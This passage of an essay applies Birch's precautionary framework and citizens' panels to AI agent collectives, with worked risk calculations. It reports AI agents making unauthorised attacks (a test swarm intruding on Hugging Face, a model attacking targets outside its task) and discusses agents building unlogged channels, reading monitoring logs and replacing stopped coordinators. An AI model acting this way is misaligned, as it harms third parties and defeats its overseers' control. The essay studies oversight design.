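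Birch does not call this view unreasonable, since many scientists still think that conscious experience depends on the cortex. He objects that the task force presented it to doctors with such certainty when research on the brain basis of consciousness was in its infancy. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp traced basic emotions to a region of the midbrain, and stimulating that region does produce emotional experiences. If he was right, a patient could lose most of the cortex and still suffer. Birch is not convinced by Panksepp's interpretation but thinks it is credible enough to call for precautions.

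Later research has shown that the diagnosis can be unreliable. Specialists who re-examined patients with disorders of consciousness found that about 40% of the original diagnoses were wrong. Adrian Owen's team asked patients in a brain scanner to imagine playing tennis for "yes" and walking around their home for "no", and one outwardly unresponsive patient answered as accurately as healthy volunteers. In 2019 Jan Claassen's team detected brain responses to spoken commands in 16 of 104 patients, although they warned that about five of the 16 were probably flukes.

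These studies show that doctors had less reason than they thought to treat an unresponsive patient as unconscious. They do not show that the task force was wrong about pain, because a patient who can answer questions may have been misdiagnosed. British guidance from 2020 tells doctors to take groans and grimaces as signs of discomfort unless there is clear evidence to the contrary.

In his précis, Birch argues that officials and doctors have often overlooked grave risks because they were too sure that a being felt nothing. With AI collectives, people could be too sure in either direction. Someone who thinks of language models as mere text predictors may dismiss a swarm too quickly, and someone who reads a vivid transcript about "the collective" may be convinced too easily.

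A panel can reduce this risk by giving a separate verdict for each serious account of group agency. It might report that a swarm is an agent on the functional account and probably not on the enactivist one. An official who wanted a yes or no would find this frustrating, but could see how much the verdict depended on the choice of theory, which the 1994 statement did not make clear to doctors.

### Values hidden in factual advice

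Birch describes another danger, which he calls the "tyranny of expert values". In March 2020 epidemiologists advised the British government to close schools as soon as was practical. How far closures would slow the virus was a scientific question, but whether slowing it was worth the harm to children, whom scientists already thought to be at very low risk, was a question about values. Birch objects that the advisers had to strike this balance themselves and that no democratic process examined how they had done so, though he does not say they got it wrong.

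Adding ethicists to the panel would not solve the problem. Birch thinks ethicists can explain what is at stake and propose consistent ways to resolve it, but have no special insight into how much each value should count. He therefore leaves the choice of precautions to citizens.

The 2021 team made some of those choices itself, before Birch proposed handing them to citizens. It recommended banning declawing, in which fishermen remove a crab's claws and return the animal to the sea. It called the ban low-cost, but that depends on whose costs one counts. It also expressed high confidence that declawing causes suffering in crabs, although it had rated the evidence that crabs are sentient as "strong" rather than "very strong". Perhaps the team meant that declawing causes suffering if crabs can suffer at all, but a minister could easily miss that condition.

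Advice about AI systems can mix facts and values in the same way. When OpenAI's on-call responders said on 27 June that there was no need to stop the run, their advice depended on how dangerous the agents were and on how much danger would justify an interruption. A panel would face the same problem in deciding whether the evidence about a swarm was strong enough that ignoring it would be irresponsible. An engineer who has lost weeks of work to false alarms and an investigator who has seen small intrusions become large ones could agree on every fact and still reach different decisions.

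### What officials mean by "realistic possibility"

A panel's wording can also hide disagreements. Many British officials use the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment's "probability yardstick", which fixes what certain phrases mean.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
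| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

Birch likes the idea of a fixed vocabulary but not this version. He thinks a one in twenty chance is hardly remote, and that "likely" covers too wide a range. His main objection is to the 40% floor for a "realistic possibility". The phrase may suit an analyst telling a minister that something is nearly as likely as not, but it is a poor threshold for precautions. A surgeon would not start cutting if there were a one in ten chance that the patient was awake, yet that chance counts as "highly unlikely" on the yardstick.

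A sensible threshold for taking precautions can be low. Suppose that missing a group agent would be ten times as bad as taking precautions when the swarm is only a crowd. If *p* is the probability that the swarm is a group agent, precautions are worth taking when 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/11, about 9%. If missing a group agent is only twice as bad, the threshold rises to a third, which is still below 40%. The choice between ten and two is a value judgement, and if a panel published its ratio, other people could challenge it.

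A British panel on AI would probably include people who had learned the probability yardstick in security work. If the definition of an agency candidate mentioned a "realistic possibility", one member might take that to mean a probability of 40% and another 5%. They could then spend a long meeting arguing about the swarm because they interpreted the phrase differently.

Birch also wants experts to state their confidence separately from the probability, using levels like those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The confidence level describes how good the evidence for the probability is. A panel might say with high confidence that a swarm is unlikely to replace its coordinator, because it had tested this 50 times. Another panel might say the same with low confidence, because it had read a few transcripts. The second panel should run more tests before anyone relies on its answer.

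### What a panel on AI collectives would need

The panel would need engineers who understand the models and security investigators who can reconstruct what the agents did. It would also need somebody who studies human organisations, and a statistician to account for subgroups of a large swarm that will look coordinated by chance. It should include at least two philosophers who disagree about group agency, perhaps a follower of List and a follower of Spiegel. The 1994 task force might have written a more careful statement if one of its members had shared Panksepp's view.

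Most of the evidence about a swarm is in the developer's private logs, so outsiders could not recheck the panel's verdict as they could the 2021 review. Independence therefore matters more for this panel than it did for crabs. The developer should not choose the members or the reviewers, or be able to stop publication. Its engineers know things nobody else does, so the panel should question them as witnesses, much as the 2021 team consulted Crook.

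Two independent investigations in 2026 had complementary strengths. Wijk and colleagues could read the transcripts of a real collective but could not rerun the attack to see what would have happened without the chief coordinator.

*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) describes experiments by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the safeguards against hacking switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

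Because the institute could repeat its tests, it could measure how often something happened. But these rates describe how a model behaves, not how a thousand copies would make decisions together. A panel on collectives would need METR's access to transcripts and the institute's ability to run experiments, preferably on whole groups. Both investigations depended on OpenAI's cooperation, since METR's investigators worked on its premises and only the company could supply an unreleased model. A panel that can work only by invitation will learn less about developers that have more to hide.

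### Can anyone check the experts?

AI experts do not have a reassuring record of judging their own field. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median AI expert it surveyed was substantially underestimating progress. Taking the median cancels out individual errors only if some are too high and others too low. Predicting what models will achieve differs from classifying a group of them, but experts who underestimate individual models will probably underestimate the group too.

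Other fields have methods for getting better answers from experts. In the Delphi method, experts answer separately, see one another's anonymous answers and then revise their own, which prevents the most senior person from swaying the others. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that also asks experts questions whose answers the organisers already know. It gives more weight to experts who do well on these questions and whose stated certainty matches how often they are right. Comparisons with simple averages have generally favoured this weighting, although critics argue that its advantage shrinks on new questions.

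Researchers could use Cooke's method for many factual questions about AI collectives, but not to find out who is good at judging sentience, because nobody knows the correct answers. Before a test, each panel member could predict whether a swarm will appoint a new coordinator if the overseer removes the old one, or whether a false entry in the shared notes will change what most members do. The panel could then run the test and score the predictions. After a few dozen such tests, it would know whose judgement to trust about swarms it had no time to test.

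Scoring well on these questions would not make anyone an authority on whether List or Spiegel is right about groups. It also would not help with vague cases, such as how many agents must respect a veto, where people have to choose where to draw the line. The people a bad choice would harm have at least as good a claim to make that choice as the panel does.

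## Which precautions would be proportionate?

After experts have classified a swarm as an agency candidate, somebody still has to decide how to respond. Birch leaves that decision to a panel of ordinary citizens, who apply four "PARC" tests to each possible response: permissibility in principle, adequacy, reasonable necessity and consistency. He designed the tests with crabs, unresponsive patients and possibly sentient machines in mind, but he illustrates them with pesticides and pandemics, and they suit any risk where people disagree about how much precaution is enough.

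### The four tests

A response is permissible in principle if it could form part of an ethical policy in the right circumstances. Lawyers first remove any option that violates an absolute right, such as the right not to be tortured or enslaved. Most rights are not absolute, and governments may restrict them as a proportionate means to a legitimate aim, which is how lockdowns could be lawful in 2020. Birch therefore expects the lawyers to remove very few options. The citizens can also reject a legal option that is too far from the values they share. For example, a panel might find compulsory vaccination so wrong that it sees no point in comparing it with other options, even if the lawyers allow it.

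A response is adequate if it reduces the risk to an acceptable level. If no permissible option can do that, the one that reduces the risk most counts as adequate. Without this second rule, a panel in 2020 would have had to reject every measure against COVID-19, since none made the risk acceptable. Experts can estimate how far each option would reduce a risk, but how much risk to accept, such as the chance of a crash when driving, is a question of values.

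Reasonable necessity requires that a response impose no more harm or cost than it needs to be adequate. In 2018 the EU banned three neonicotinoid pesticides that scientists had linked to the collapse of bee colonies. It could have banned all synthetic pesticides, but officials thought that would be excessive for the threat they had identified. Birch takes no side on whether they were right, and allows that citizens might have wanted to go further.

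Consistency concerns how a response fits with other responses to risk. In the summer of 2020, for example, the British government encouraged people to return to restaurants while it prepared for a second wave of Covid-19 infections. Daniel Steel has emphasised that a response can also undermine itself by creating a new threat serious enough to justify undoing it. Critics of school closures argued that lost learning, isolation and abuse were harms of that kind. The European Commission takes consistency to mean following precedent, but Birch rejects this because new evidence can be a good reason to break with the past. A panel that breaks with precedent should do so knowingly and be able to explain why.

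| Test | What experts tell the panel | What the citizens decide |
|---|---|---|
| Permissibility in principle | Which rights the response would restrict, and what other harms are likely | Whether it departs too far from shared values |
| Adequacy | How much each option would reduce the risk, and how confident they are | How much risk is acceptable |
| Reasonable necessity | What each adequate option would cost, and who would pay | Whether they could justify those costs to the people who pay |
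| Consistency | How people manage comparable risks, and what new risks the response creates | Whether to change the response or break with past practice |

### A hundred and fifty citizens

Birch was sceptical of citizens' panels until he answered questions from some. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics ran public dialogues on genome editing in 2021 and 2022, and he worried about "expertise laundering", in which experts give the public their opinions and hear them back as the will of the people. The members deferred to the experts on science but disagreed with them about values. They noticed, for example, that breeding disease-resistant animals could entrench intensive farming when it ought to be shrinking.

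His own design has about 150 members, chosen by stratified random sampling. The organisers divide the population by characteristics such as age and region and draw lots within each group, so that the panel resembles the country. The size is a compromise between the samples of at least 1,000 that pollsters want and the 10 to 25 people that a good discussion needs. The members therefore hear the evidence together, debate it in small groups, and reunite to vote.

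Before the panel meets, the organisers publish a shortlist of feasible options, and stakeholders can force them to add others. Birch wants this safeguard because experts drew up the shortlists at Climate Assembly UK, and a Green Party plan with a carbon tax of £500 a tonne does not seem to have reached the members. The options also have to be specific. At the assembly, 99% of members supported forests and better forest management. The main parties were then promising anything from 30 million to 100million new trees a year, and the vote did not help choose between those targets. A vote by a panel on AI for "better monitoring of agents" would be just as vague.

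The panel sits for six days. On the first day, the members hear from experts and stakeholders and decide whether to add members from groups that the decision would affect unusually severely. They then spend about a day on each test, vote on it, and set aside any option that fails. On the last day, they discuss and vote on final recommendations drafted by a secretariat. Elected politicians can accept, amend or overturn the recommendations.

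A panel on AI collectives would have good reason to add members who run systems that a swarm might attack, such as hospital network managers, and small developers who would have to pay for the precautions. The panel would not have to decide whether the swarm is an agent.

### A run of 1,000 agents

Suppose a developer wants to run 1,000 agents that can exchange messages. Experts estimate a 2% chance that, in any one run, some of them will take serious unauthorised action together. The citizens decide that 0.5% would be acceptable. These figures are invented, and real ones would have wide margins of error.

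| Option | Risk per run | Price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading users' private messages in secret | Irrelevant | Users' privacy | Fails permissibility |
| Monitoring each agent separately | 2% | Nothing extra | Fails adequacy |
| One log of all messages between agents, with a control that stops the whole group | 0.4% | 3% extra cost | Goes on to consistency |
| Cap on group size | 0.3% | 25% of output | Fails reasonable necessity |
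| Ban on such runs | 0% | All output | Fails reasonable necessity |

Secretly reading users' messages fails because users who do not know about it cannot object or go elsewhere. A panel could reject it for that reason without asking how well it works. The objection is to the secrecy, since privacy is not an absolute right and governments can restrict it for good reasons. If the developer told its users and asked for their consent, the panel could judge that as a separate option alongside the others.

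Monitoring each agent separately leaves the risk at four times the acceptable level. One monitor may see its agent write notes and another may see its agent run a harmless test, while the plan is visible only in the messages between the agents.

The cap still lets the developer run all 1,000 agents, but in smaller groups that cannot contact one another. The groups repeat each other's work, which reduces output by a quarter. The cap is slightly safer than the log, but the log already brings the risk below 0.5%. The panel would therefore be giving up a quarter of the output for a further reduction it has said it does not need. The ban is disproportionate for the same reason.

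Birch thinks it would be proportionate to ban octopus farming because no milder measure would be adequate. Octopuses are solitary, injure one another when crowded, and need enriched individual tanks that no farm could afford.

The outcome in the worked case depends heavily on the citizens' choice of 0.5%. If they had chosen 0.35%, the log would have been inadequate and the cap would have been selected. At 0.2%, only the ban would have been adequate. At 2%, separate monitoring would have been enough and the log unnecessary.

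The citizens also need to know how often the developer will take the risk. If it carries out 100 independent runs a year, each with a 0.5% chance of an incident, the chance of at least one is about 39%. That chance is 33% with the log and 87% with separate monitoring. Someone who is comfortable with a 0.5% risk per run may feel differently about a 39% risk per year, so the experts should present both figures before the vote.

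### Using cost-benefit figures

An economist might prefer to compare costs directly, without a threshold. Suppose the run costs $100,000 and its output is worth $200,000. The log costs $3,000 and the cap reduces output by $50,000, so the cap costs $47,000 more per run. The cap prevents one more incident than the log in every 1,000 runs, so each extra incident prevented costs $47 million. Choosing the log over separate monitoring costs less than $190,000 for each extra incident prevented.

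Birch would give the panel these figures as evidence for its debates on adequacy and reasonable necessity. A member who thought the cap was a modest extra precaution would learn that it is extremely expensive. But he opposes basing the decision on the figures alone. The best choice depends on how bad an incident would be, and an incident might mean stolen medical records or a town without electricity. With the log, a run earns $97,000 before any losses from incidents. An analyst who values the average incident at $10 million will expect incidents to cost $40,000 a run and recommend going ahead with the log. One who values it at $30 million will expect them to cost $120,000 a run and recommend the ban. The cap is never the best option on these figures, because if incidents were bad enough to make it better than the log, the ban would be better still. The panel should see the value the analyst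 has put on an incident and debate it.

Ng (2017), an economist who commented on Birch's earlier rules for animals, thinks precaution is best justified as a way of maximising expected net welfare. Paying for protection against an unlikely disaster makes sense because the disaster would be so much worse than the expense. When the choice is as lopsided as $190,000 against $47 million, this approach will usually give a sensible answer with much less debate.

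Welfare is hard to measure. Some of Birch's colleagues at the LSE favour a unit called the WELLBY, a year of life adjusted for well-being, as a common measure for public policy. He objects that anyone who constructs such a unit must first decide what makes a life go well, and many people reasonably disagree about that. Nobody knows how to compare a dog's WELLBY with a human's, either. A panel on AI collectives would at least deal mostly with harms to people, but it would still have to compare delayed medical research with a stranger's stolen records.

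### Does the log create a new risk?

The log still has to pass the consistency test. One precedent is that financial regulators already make banks record their traders' phone calls. The panel should also ask what risk the developer accepts from a single powerful agent with access to the same systems. If the developer accepts a 3% risk per run, it would be odd to insist on 0.5% for a group that could do no more damage.

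The more serious problem is that the log would contain the passwords, security weaknesses and customers' data that agents discuss when they work on software. An intruder who stole it would get all of this at once. The agents might also find a way to read the log. In July the collective improvised a message board as its shared memory, and a complete, searchable log would serve that purpose much better. The precaution would then strengthen one of the markers of group agency.

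A control that stops 1,000 agents at once brings risks too. An outsider could trigger it, and agents that stop in the middle of moving a hospital's records may leave the records in a worse state than if they had finished.

Suppose the experts put the chance of a leak at 0.3% a run, and the citizens think a leak would be about as bad as an unauthorised group action. Together the risks come to roughly 0.7%, above the level the citizens set. In such cases, Birch advises looking for a response that is proportionate to both risks. The developer could encrypt the log, store it where the agents cannot reach it, let only a few people read it and delete each entry after 30 days. If that reduced the chance of a leak to 0.05%, the total would be about 0.45%, low enough for the log to pass.

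Deleting messages has a drawback, because investigators may need them. On about 20 July, OpenAI traced the intrusion at Hugging Face to its own tests. The company's repairs wiped the late-June messages from the board. A log that kept entries for 30 days would still have held them, but a one-week log would not.

The 0.4% estimate also assumes that the log catches every message. The July agents communicated through a channel that nobody had built for them, and a log of official channels would have been empty. Before relying on the figure, the panel should ask whether engineers have tried to send messages that bypass the log, and how often they succeeded.

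### Whose attitude to risk?

In *The varieties of precaution*, a commentary on Birch's book, the bioethicist Tomasz Żuradzki (2026) argues that this kind of reasoning needs a clearer distinction between competing forms of risk aversion, because they support different policies.

In the worked case, some cautious people care most about avoiding the worst outcome, and they would pay for the cap or the ban. Others hate spending money that achieves nothing. The log changes the outcome of only about 16 runs in every 1,000, so they might prefer to spend the 3% on something certain to help. A third group distrusts uncertain odds. They would doubt the 0.4%, which depends on how well a new system works, and would favour the ban because it prevents the run altogether. A panel instructed to err on the side of caution would not know which of these people to follow.

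The vote on acceptable risk reveals such differences, since each member has to defend a number to the others. Sometimes the differences will not matter. According to Rethink Priorities' *Risk Aversion in Wild Animal Welfare*, doing nothing for wild animals is hard to justify whatever one's attitude to risk. A panel could look for similar agreement by first discarding any option that loses under every attitude to risk its members hold. Separate monitoring might remain, because people who hate wasted effort may like it.

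Voting does not fully settle whose attitude to risk should count. Birch says the people taking a risk should decide what level is acceptable. The risks of driving fall mostly on drivers and passengers, who also get the benefit, whereas a swarm's developer gets the output while strangers whose servers it attacks bear much of the risk. Hugging Face gained nothing from OpenAI's test. Most of the 150 citizens will never be a target, and they may accept too much risk on behalf of people who could be. Co-opted members can say so and vote, but they will remain a minority. The panel's best protection against this is the requirement to justify the result to those affected. If the members cannot explain to a hospital why it should accept a 0.5% risk for someone else's research, they should choose a lower figure.

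Żuradzki also asks for a justification, specific to each domain, of the priority Birch gives to not treating sentient beings as though they felt nothing. Kaczmarek (2026), in *The Moral Status of AI and the Precautionary Principle*, doubts that this priority is the cautious choice for AI. She argues that crediting AI with moral status is already causing harm, such as cases of so-called AI psychosis and people diverting care to chatbots from beings who clearly need it. The harms of denying status to a sentient AI might be worse, but they are still hypothetical.

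Her argument does not carry over directly to swarms, because the July attack did damage whether or not the attackers formed one agent. But it shows that a panel cannot take the priority for granted. Missing a threat matters far more when a swarm has access to a power grid than when it sorts invoices.

Another worry is that the panel will be too comfortable with the status quo. In their review *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2026), Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that Birch's principles look radical but his proposals are conservative, largely because of the word "reasonably". Birch predicts that no inclusive panel would ban driving or pesticides, although both kill enormous numbers of insects that he regards as sentience candidates. A public that depended on AI swarms for its medicines might likewise find every expensive precaution unreasonable. The procedure cannot prevent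 that, though it would force the panel's members to give their reasons in public.

### Slow panels and fast models

Organisers may need months to consult on a shortlist, recruit 150 people and hold the meetings. By the time they had a verdict on a particular swarm, its developer would probably have replaced it.

A panel should therefore not judge particular swarms. For new kinds of farm, Birch says that citizens should help to establish a licensing scheme, but that convening them for individual licences would overuse them. Because people's views about acceptable risk change more slowly than AI models do, citizens could likewise set the 0.5% limit and decide which precautions are acceptable, and engineers could apply those decisions to each new configuration.

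An attack that unfolds in hours leaves no time for a panel, so who may stop the group, and on what evidence, must be decided before the run. For smaller organisations, Birch suggests a few experts and lay members applying the same four tests. A manager who has no time even for that can ask whether she could justify her choice to a citizens' panel. He considers this imagined panel a poor substitute for a real one, and rejects it for managers who have time but find a real panel inconvenient.

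He also proposes a run-ahead principle, under which measures on potentially sentient AI should at any time go beyond what present systems would justify and take account of the risks of credible future developments. He compares a sudden breakthrough to the atomic bomb, which surprised nearly everyone outside the Manhattan Project before society had discussed any rules for its use.

Applied strictly to the worked case, the principle would replace a 3% expense with a ban because of a forecast, which is an alarming result. Suppose that better models double the risk every six months. With the log, the risk would rise from 0.4% to the 0.5% limit in about two months. With the cap, it would rise from 0.3% to the limit in a little over four. To stay within the limit for a whole year, an option would have to start at 0.125% or less, and only the ban does.

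Birch leaves open how restrictive the measures should be, so his principle does not require this. A panel could approve the log now and decide in advance what will happen if the measured risk passes 0.5%. The developer might, for example, have to divide the swarm into smaller groups, and then stop such runs unless it had found something better. The rules would still run ahead of the technology, and the developer would face the stricter measures only if the forecast came true. But somebody would have to keep measuring the risk, and it should not be only the developer.

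The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial conscious experience or knowingly risks doing so. In support, Birch suggests that many people would go back to the 1950s, if they could, to stop the breeding of super-fast-growing chickens before intensive farms filled up with them. He thinks the ban deserves discussion but may go beyond what is reasonably necessary, and he sees no good way to define its scope. A ban based on current theories of consciousness would cover some very simple programs but miss large language models, and one wide enough to include those models would cover almost the whole AI industry.

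A moratorium on swarms would be easier to define, because inspectors can count agents. Inspectors would also have to find out whether the agents could communicate, not just whether the designers intended them to.

### Licences and codes of practice

Birch prefers licensing to a moratorium. A company that wanted to farm insects, for instance, would need a licence, which would require it to follow a code of good practice and admit inspectors. If no code existed, the company would pay for one, but the licensing authority would choose the independent experts who wrote it. He proposes a similar licence for companies that try to create artificial sentience candidates, or whose work carries even a small risk of doing so.

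He suggests that, under the code on AI, the company would explain how the benefits of its work might balance the risks, and an independent panel would assess the explanation. As soon as anyone observed behaviour that counts as a marker of sentience in animals, the company would publish it. It would also disclose what work it was doing, what kinds of candidates it was producing, and how many.

A code for AI collectives could keep this structure. Developers would explain why a task needs a large group of agents and how many will run together. They would have to report immediately if the agents opened their own communication channel or began taking orders from a coordinator. Under such a code, OpenAI would have had to report the improvised message board that its staff found on 27 June, more than a week before the agents that attacked Hugging Face began to gather. The code would also set requirements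 for the log, its safeguards and the control that stops the group.

Companies will object that disclosure gives away trade secrets. Birch points to animal experiments in Britain, where scientists must by law justify their work to independent panel members who are bound by strict confidentiality.

A more difficult objection is that precaution favours companies already in the market. Birch expects that commissioning a new code would cost tens of thousands. That is trivial for a developer that spends billions on computing, but for a start-up with three employees it could equal most of one employee's annual salary. Established firms may also help to write the code, and will naturally describe the systems they already have. A licence that applies only to new ventures would also leave out existing practices. People in the shellfish industry have defended one such practice, cutting off shrimps'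 eyestalks to make them breed, on the grounds that nobody has proved that it causes suffering.

The consistency test addresses the last of these complaints, since a panel that restricts a newcomer's swarm should also restrict an established company's swarm if it carries the same risk. A licensing authority could cover the expense of the code with a levy based on how many agents each company runs together. The 3% for the log already scales with the size of the run. Small groups of agents with limited access to outside systems might not need a licence.

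Developers' influence over the drafting is harder to deal with. The independent experts drafting the code will need to learn from engineers at the largest developers, since few other people have run thousands of agents at once, and some of the engineers' assumptions will end up in the text. Open consultation would at least give smaller companies a chance to object.

Birch accepts that some firms would move to countries with looser rules. He argues that regulators should encourage innovation selectively, and is not troubled if they discourage the ethically risky kinds. This is fairly persuasive for farms, because a cruel farm abroad does no extra harm to animals at home, but less so for swarms, because an AI collective running in one country can attack computers in any other.

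### The rules in 2026

Lawmakers have so far written rules mainly for models, products and companies rather than groups of agents. The European Union's AI Act comes close to the option that survived the worked case, since it requires high-risk AI systems to keep automatic logs and to allow a person to stop them. These duties do not yet apply, and they will cover only particular uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. They also apply to each "system", so a company that treated 1,000 agents as 1,000 systems, rather than as one, might never consider the whole group or record what passed between its members. The July attack came out of a test, and the Act generally exempts testing done before a product goes on the market.

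California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from using their models internally, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. But each developer writes its own framework, whereas Birch's licence would require an independent expert to approve it. The law also defines a catastrophe as something like 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, so an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face might fall well below that threshold.

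Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI, also published in January 2026, is closer to the subject because it recognises that agents can produce unexpected results when they interact. It advises organisations to limit in advance what their agents can do and to keep people accountable for them. None of these rules requires anyone to ask the public how much risk from a group of agents is acceptable, so in practice the developers choose their own equivalent of the 0.5%.

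## Does protecting people require knowing whether the collective is an agent?

The citizens in the worked case approved a log and a stop control for 1,000 agents without deciding whether those agents formed one agent. A panel on crabs could not avoid asking whether crabs are sentient, because the case for Birch's proposed ban on boiling animals alive depends entirely on the chance that they are. He proposes the ban because boiling may prolong and intensify the animals' suffering. If crabs feel nothing, boiling them harms nobody, and the ban only makes cooks spend more time and money.

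A swarm that is only an aggregate can still injure people, so a precaution may be due whether or not it is an agent. In a book about sentience, Birch similarly sets aside the risk that a vastly superior AI could end humanity, because AI would pose it "sentient or not".

### A game about words

Groups of AI systems can reach outcomes that none of their members favoured, without any plan to do so. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, PNAS, August 2026) shows this with a simple coordination game. In each round, two agents drawn at random from a population each pick one of two words without seeing the other's choice. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points, and if they differ, both lose 50. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. The instructions mention only the agent's own score and do not reveal the wider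 population, yet after many rounds nearly all the agents usually end up using the same word.

The researchers used four models (Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Qwen QwQ-32B and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B) and eleven pairs of words with social meaning, such as "man" and "woman". Every population consisted of copies of one model. Because running huge populations of live models would be too expensive, the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, of which there are 1,365 when an agent remembers five encounters. The simulated agents drew their words from these tables, which allowed populations of two to a million agents, according to Quadir, who summarised the study for City St George's, University of London.

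The shortcut seems sound. In an earlier preprint, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) compared the table for Phi-4 with 1,000 live answers to each of 64 histories. The table and the live answers differed significantly for four histories, about as many as chance would produce.

In groups of 24, the population's choice often departed from what its members preferred before playing. Some groups amplified a slight preference until they almost always settled on that word. Others had members with no initial preference and still reliably favoured one word, and a few settled on the word their members had initially disfavoured. The direction also depended on the model. All four models began with nearly the same attitude to "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his".

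Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o populations chose between "White" and "African", they settled on "African" in about 60% of runs with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and every run with 1,000. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Size could also reverse the result. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to choose "gay", so testing the model alone or in groups of five would have missed the reversal.

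In a small group, a few lucky matches at the start can carry either word to victory. In a large group the luck averages out, and the result depends on how agents respond to the histories they accumulate. Flint and colleagues describe very large populations with an equation for *x*<sub>k</sub>, the share of agents whose memory is in state *k*:

d*x*<sub>k</sub>/d*t* = −*x*<sub>k</sub> + Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> *x*<sub>i</sub> *x*<sub>j</sub> *P*<sub>k</sub>(*i*, *j*)

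Here *P*<sub>k</sub>(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent in state *i* moves to state *k* after meeting an agent in state *j*. The double sum adds the agents that arrive in state *k*, and the first term subtracts those that leave it. For some models and words, consensus is stable on only one of the two words. For others, consensus on either word is stable, and the population's starting point determines which one it reaches. In a few cases neither consensus is stable, which explains why large Llama populations never agreed on "less" or "more".

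Flint and colleagues do not claim that any of these populations is an agent. Their equation predicts the group's choice from how its members respond to one another, so on List's test, attributing a goal to the group would explain nothing further. They also distinguish their "bias", a mismatch between individual preferences and the group's choice, from a conflict with human values. All the agents in a population ran on the same model, and any agent could interact with any other. When agents could also give short reasons for their choices, the bias still appeared and grew with population size, but the researchers have not yet tested every outcome in that version, including reversal.

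Suppose that AI agents screening job applications learn from one another's decisions. Even if each agent is neutral on its own, the group might come to reject one kind of applicant almost every time. Those applicants would have a serious complaint whether or not the group was itself an agent.

### Removing the culprits

Finding the members that caused the problem may not solve it, even in an aggregate. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied populations in which agents see everyone else's opinion and remember nothing. The experimenters repeatedly pick one agent, tell it what the others think, and ask which of two positions it supports. Across nine models and a hundred pairs of positions, one formula fits the chance of choosing the first position in almost every case:

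*P* = ½[1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *b*))]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. *m* measures the division of opinion, from −1 when everybody holds the second position to 1 when everybody holds the first. *β* is the pull of the majority, and *b* is the model's own leaning. If *β* = 2 and *b* = 0.1, for example, an agent chooses the first position 60% of the time when the group is evenly split, but only 4% of the time when 95% of the group holds the second. A population that starts with a large majority for the second position will therefore tend to stay there, even though every member leans slightly towards the first.

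De Marzo and colleagues also added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion. On a question about gender, 35 stubborn agents converted a population of 50, which kept its new opinion after the experimenters removed them. On renewable energy, even 225 had no lasting effect.

If an overseer removed the 35, the problem they caused would remain. The result also suggests that a goal that survives the replacement of members is weaker evidence of group agency. A magnet stays magnetized after the field that produced it is gone, but not because it has a goal of doing so. The population similarly keeps its opinion but does nothing to defend it, so a strong enough push in the other direction will flip it back.

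### What an agent would do differently

The best reason to classify a collective as an agent or an aggregate is that an agent changes what it does when something gets in its way. The main reason to ignore the classification is that aggregates can also do harm and can outlast the cause of the harm.

Dividing a large Llama population into groups of five would prevent the reversal that appears at six, because the groups would not try to reunite. A collective that needed its full size to reach some goal might try to restore contact, and might replace a coordinator that an overseer shut down. It would be safer to stop all the members of such a group at once, after checking that none of them can launch replacements. It might also be unwise to announce the plan on a channel the agents can read.

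If a group makes decisions as a group, an overseer may also be able to redirect all of it by changing its shared notes or its coordinator's instructions. An aggregate, such as a traffic jam, has no such point of control. Regulators rely on a company's ability to make decisions as a group when they fine it and leave its managers to work out which employees need to change.

A group agent will often be more dangerous than a mere aggregate. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* notes that the ability to plan towards complex goals makes AI agents more useful, but also more harmful if their goals are bad. It also warns that a group might combine individually harmless abilities to get past safeguards and carry out a cyberattack. But aggregates are not always less dangerous. The same paper points out that competition can lead individually rational agents to use up a shared resource rapidly, and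 in that case there is no group goal for an overseer to change.

### When the answer changes the decision

A simple calculation shows when the overseer needs to know. Suppose that stopping the whole group costs *c* and removes all the harm it would otherwise do. The expected harm is *h*<sub>1</sub> if the collective is an agent and *h*<sub>0</sub> if it is not, with *h*<sub>1</sub> larger than *h*<sub>0</sub>. If *p* is the probability that it is an agent, then letting it run leads to an expected harm of *p* × *h*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *p*) × *h*<sub>0</sub>. The stop pays when this is greater than *c*. Rearranging gives

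*p* > (*c* − *h*<sub>0</sub>) / (*h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>0</sub>)

With *c* = 10 and *h*<sub>1</sub> = 100, the threshold depends on how much harm a mere aggregate would do:

| Expected harm if the collective is not an agent (*h*<sub>0</sub>) | The stop pays if the probability of agency is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 5 | 5.3% |
| 9 | 1.1% |
| 20 | Any value, including zero |

The first row has the same structure as the crab case, where the precaution achieves nothing if the classification is negative. In the last row, the harm from an aggregate is already twice the cost of the stop, so the overseer should act without waiting for the group to be classified. If the stop cost 120, it would not be justified even if the group were certainly an agent. The classification can therefore change the decision only when the cost lies between *h*<sub>0</sub> and *h*<sub>1</sub>.

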